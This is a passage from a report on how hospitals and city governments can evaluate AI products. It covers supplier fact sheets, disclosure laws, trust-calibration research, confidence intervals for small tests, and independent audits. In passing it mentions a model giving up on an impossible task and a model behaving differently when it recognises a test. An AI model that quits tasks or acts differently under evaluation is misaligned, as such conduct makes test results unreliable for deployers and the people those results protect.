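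Suppliers treated the form partly as marketing. The coalition posts completed sheets in a searchable register, so a sheet may be the first thing a customer sees about a product, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some answered the question about performance with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would want to know this figure, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. Some buyers preferred such answers, including a city finance specialist who cared only about how the AI would solve the problem.

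Suppliers also had reasons for withholding information that don't imply a bad product. Anything they write to a public agency may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and they feared that competitors would copy their methods. Many build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. These reasons explain the gaps about training data better than they explain the missing test results. A supplier can count its own product's errors without knowing how the underlying model was trained, and an error rate reveals little about methods. It may still prefer to leave the error rate blank, because a product with a published rate of 8% can look worse than a rival product with no published rate.

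The sheets do help start a conversation. A privacy specialist at one city described a supplier that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Another supplier wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A city learns very little from that answer, but it can then ask who reviews the outputs, how many they see and how often they change one.

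Kuehnert and colleagues consider this the form's main value, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone. But their evidence for this value comes from interviews, and they did not count how often a sheet led to a better answer or changed a purchase. They also partnered with the coalition's leaders, who have an interest in the form being useful. A large city with a privacy office can manage a long exchange with each supplier, but a town whose finance specialist handles the purchase probably can't, and would gain more from a form that required a number.

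### Fact sheets, system cards and independent reports

Developers of large models publish much longer documents called system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These often contain more unfavourable results than any supplier's fact sheet. But they describe a model, whereas a hospital usually buys a product that another company has built on the model, with its own instructions, databases and filters. The hospital therefore can't learn from a system card how often a discharge chatbot overlooks an infected wound, even if the card reports how readily the underlying model gave up on an impossible task.

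| Document | Main readers | What a deployer can learn from it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's fact sheet | Buyers | What the product is for, and sometimes a performance figure | Often only a reviewer who looks for missing answers |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, journalists | How a model did on tests the developer chose | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Required disclosure | Buyers and regulators | A fixed list of facts about the product | A regulator or certifier, mainly for compliance |
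| Independent report | Anyone | How products or models did on a test their makers didn't run | Its authors, and readers if they publish the data |

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies disclose selectively to control what people think of them and to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, names broad categories of training data for ChatGPT but not the datasets. A list of the datasets would matter a great deal to someone whose work the company may have copied. A deployer needs it less, because even a complete list would not reveal how often the product fails. A deployer who has to choose what to press a supplier for should usually choose test results over details of its training data.

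Independent reports, such as the NOHARM study of medical AI, are the best source for comparing products, since every product gets the same test. But such reports exist for few uses, and suppliers can often keep their products out of them.

No single document can serve all these readers. A purchasing committee needs a page or two about the product, while an auditor needs the test questions, the answers and the scoring rules. A supplier could publish the short version and give the rest to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, which would also address the fear that competitors will copy its methods. The short version would then be more trustworthy, because auditors could tell if the supplier had left out something important.

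### What the law requires

Until the end of 2026, US law requires a disclosure of this kind for some medical AI. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use federally certified record software. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with this software has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. They include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, how its makers validated it, how well it performs and how they will monitor it. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, encouraged clinicians to ask their developers to show them these attributes.

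The same office has now abolished the requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, which also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's auditing office (GAO), gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old duty still applied in early December.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the information were hospitals' procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians.

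This is a strong objection. A purchasing committee might read the 31 facts once and reject a tool for thousands of patients, and a count of clinicians' clicks would record almost no use. The office could still be right if few committees read the facts either, but low use by clinicians doesn't establish that. The promised savings don't show that the office is right either. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings for the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so the total doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost.

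Hospitals can still demand the same facts by contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again at every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this. Small hospitals that sign a supplier's standard contract have much less bargaining power, and they gained most from a rule that applied to everyone. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that, from the start, the rule covered only tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that bought a chatbot elsewhere had no right to these facts.

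The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its most relevant duties do not apply yet. These duties cover high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known circumstances in which the system could cause harm. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using such a system.

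In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

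Some transparency duties did take effect in August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. For instance, companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but this disclosure does not show whether the system works well.

When the main duties apply, deployers could be more likely to read the instructions than a voluntary fact sheet, because they have to follow the instructions. But the figures in the instructions may not be more reliable. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and it could meet a requirement to state accuracy by giving a percentage from an easy test.

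In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, protect patients' data, assess tools for risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality after launch and report safety incidents confidentially. It is voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it and keep its accreditation. It could still matter to small hospitals, which have to prepare for the Joint Commission's inspections anyway and may have no AI specialist to write a policy. If their policy calls for local validation, though, they would still need people to carry it out.

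### Formats that make trust more accurate

Good evidence can fail if the way a supplier presents it makes people trust the product more without helping them judge it. Suppose a nurse checks 100 chatbot answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and accepts 64 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. When the supplier presents its evidence in a new format, she accepts 72 right answers and 14 wrong ones. She trusts the chatbot more but is no better at spotting errors, since she accepts a larger share of both. With another format, she accepts 64 right answers and only 6 wrong ones, so she trusts the chatbot slightly less than she did originally but judges its answers much more accurately.

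Longer explanations and links to sources can raise trust even when the explanations don't help or the links are fake.

Statements of uncertainty can help people judge a system's answers if the statements match its real chance of being wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues selected answers whose wording matched the model's own confidence, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A disclaimer under every answer can't help people tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

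In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affect people's decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

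Certification labels can change trust a great deal, as Pfeuffer's traffic lights did, or hardly at all, as Tausch and colleagues found with a certificate for an investment adviser. Neither experiment shows that labels make trust more accurate. Whether they do depends on who awards them and for what. A buyer who trusts a green light will choose better if the certifier gives it only to chatbots that miss fewer than one infection in 200, but the light will mislead the buyer if any supplier can get one by filling in a form.

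Descriptions of a system's typical errors seem more promising, because people can use them to decide which answers to check. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people descriptions of how well an AI system handled particular kinds of cases. The 225 participants had to spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. The descriptions could make them more accurate by helping them notice the system's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it did well. An overall accuracy figure can't do either, because it is the same for every case.

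Practice with feedback sometimes helps too. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had people look for traffic lights in poor-quality images with an AI system's help. A short training session, in which people practised and learned where the system was reliable, raised their accuracy by about 5%. It helped less in a question-answering task. People who received advice on when to trust the system but no practice did worse and took longer than those without the advice.

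People may dislike the AI interface designs that help them most. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, such as having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but users gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Suppliers therefore have little commercial reason to offer them, and a deployer that wants one may have to ask for it.

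In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI system's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but this was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. A person who correctly doubts an answer also needs relevant knowledge the system lacks, or a way to check the answer. Checking is easier for a nurse who can call a surgeon than for a patient at home at midnight, who may have nobody to ask.

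Participants in all these experiments judged single answers, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work for people choosing a product. A purchasing committee could easily try one by having each member mark 20 of the product's answers as safe or unsafe before a vote, then showing them which ones specialists had rejected. The members would see some of the product's mistakes and how many they had failed to notice at the demonstration.

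### What a percentage can support

Many claims about accuracy come from small tests. Suppose a supplier reports "90% accuracy" after its product got 90 of 100 cases right. If the cases are a random sample, the Wilson formula gives the range of true accuracy rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 100 and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.885 ± 0.060, or about 83% to 94%. Over 10,000 uses, the product could plausibly make about 600 to 1,700 errors. If it had got 900 of 1,000 cases right, the interval would be 88% to 92%.

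Comparing two products takes more test cases than most buyers expect. If one product gets 90 of 100 cases right and another gets 94 of a different 100, the second leads by 4 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +11.5, so the first could still be better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 94%, a buyer would need to test each product on about 720 cases. Testing both products on the same cases can reduce this number.

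A test with no failures is even easier to misread. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. At the usual 95% level, the test is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 1%, or 100 harmful answers in 10,000 uses. The true rate may well be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials can't establish that. A buyer can estimate the upper limit for any test with no failures by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

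These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one ten times, they have 300 trials, but the chatbot may treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the rate of harmful responses could still be about 10%. The calculations also allow only for chance, so they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing or a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

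### Rewriting a vague claim

One of the fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can do almost nothing with this. For the hospital's discharge chatbot, a supplier could replace it with something like this invented statement:

> In September 2026, two nurses from outside our company reviewed version 3.2's answers to 400 questions. We drew the questions at random from English messages that adults sent to two hospitals in the month after surgery. In 360 answers (90%; 95% interval 87% to 93%), neither nurse found an error that needed correcting. Eight answers (2%; interval 1% to 4%) could have led a patient to delay urgent care. Six of the eight concerned possible wound infections. We did not test children's cases, other languages or conversations of more than one question.

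The accuracy is still 90%, but the hospital can now estimate the risk to its own patients. If they ask 5,000 questions a year, the chatbot would give dangerously reassuring answers to about 100, with an interval of about 50 to 195. Sending every question about a wound to a nurse would have prevented six of the eight dangerous answers in the test. A committee might buy the product on the condition that the supplier does this, or decide that the remaining risk is still too high. If a third of the hospital's patients speak Spanish at home, the committee would also know that the test doesn't cover them.

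The statement is about 100 words long, and a committee member can understand most of it without training in statistics. Counts such as "eight of 400" are harder to misunderstand than the R-squared values that one city asked suppliers for.

A dishonest supplier could also write such a statement, or run five tests and report only the best one. But it would have to make specific false claims, which a customer could cite in a contract dispute. Nobody can prove that a vague claim like "90% response accuracy" is false.

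### What small deployers can manage

A local trial is the best way to find out whether a product works on the deployer's own cases, and it need not take much staff time. In the scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis, the doctors spent about four hours in total filling in the assessment forms. Designing the form, organising the trial and analysing the answers probably took longer, and a small clinic may have nobody to do this work. The clinic could copy the form from a hospital that has already run a trial.

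Checking just 50 cases can reveal that a product works much worse locally than it did elsewhere. Suppose an outside test found errors in 5% of cases, and a clinic decides to investigate if it finds six or more errors in 50. If the local error rate is also 5%, the clinic has only a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the local rate is 20%, it has a 95% chance of investigating, but at 10% the chance is only 38%. A small check can therefore catch a serious mismatch, such as a sepsis model that doesn't suit the hospital's patients, but will often miss a moderate one.

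Keeping records after launch costs less than another trial and produces more cases. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record how often staff override an AI system's alerts or reverse its outputs. Its example is WISeR, a US government pilot in which AI suppliers help decide whether Medicare, the public insurer for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

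Human review changed the outcome for more than a fifth of all requests, which matters to anyone considering removing the reviewers to save money. This isn't an error rate, since a cautious system is supposed to pass doubtful requests to people. The public learned the figure only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The government had also sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers in the first three months without announcing them, so other buyers could not take them into account.

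Shared testing suits questions that one deployer can't answer alone. Comparing two chatbots on 720 cases each means reviewing 1,440 answers. At three minutes an answer, one nurse would need 72 hours, while ten clinics dividing the work would need about seven hours each. The clinics would have to agree on what counts as a failure and have their reviewers mark some of the same answers to check that they apply the rules alike. They should publish each clinic's results as well as the average, because the average alone could hide a clinic where the product does badly.

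The GovAI Coalition already has the members needed to pool safety evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that it help governments share their experience with products they have bought. This would take little effort, but customers' reports contain only the failures they noticed. A common set of test questions would add more, especially if the coalition kept some secret and replaced them regularly so that suppliers couldn't train on them. Members would also need contracts that let them publish what they find.

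Independent audits can be the most thorough, because an auditor may see the supplier's records, earlier test results and internal complaints. They are also the most expensive, and no small clinic could commission one for each product it considers. But a supplier can pay for an audit once and show the report to every customer, as it does with a SOC 2 security report.

An auditor that depends on the supplier for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central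 fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

A similar fund for AI audits could collect fees from suppliers, and a buyers' coalition, an insurer or a regulator could choose the auditors. Small deployers would get the reports without paying for them directly, though suppliers would probably pass on some of the cost in their prices. Pollution is easier to audit because instruments can measure it against a legal limit. AI auditors would first need an agreed definition of a harmful answer for each use, and they would have to repeat the audit when the supplier changed the model.
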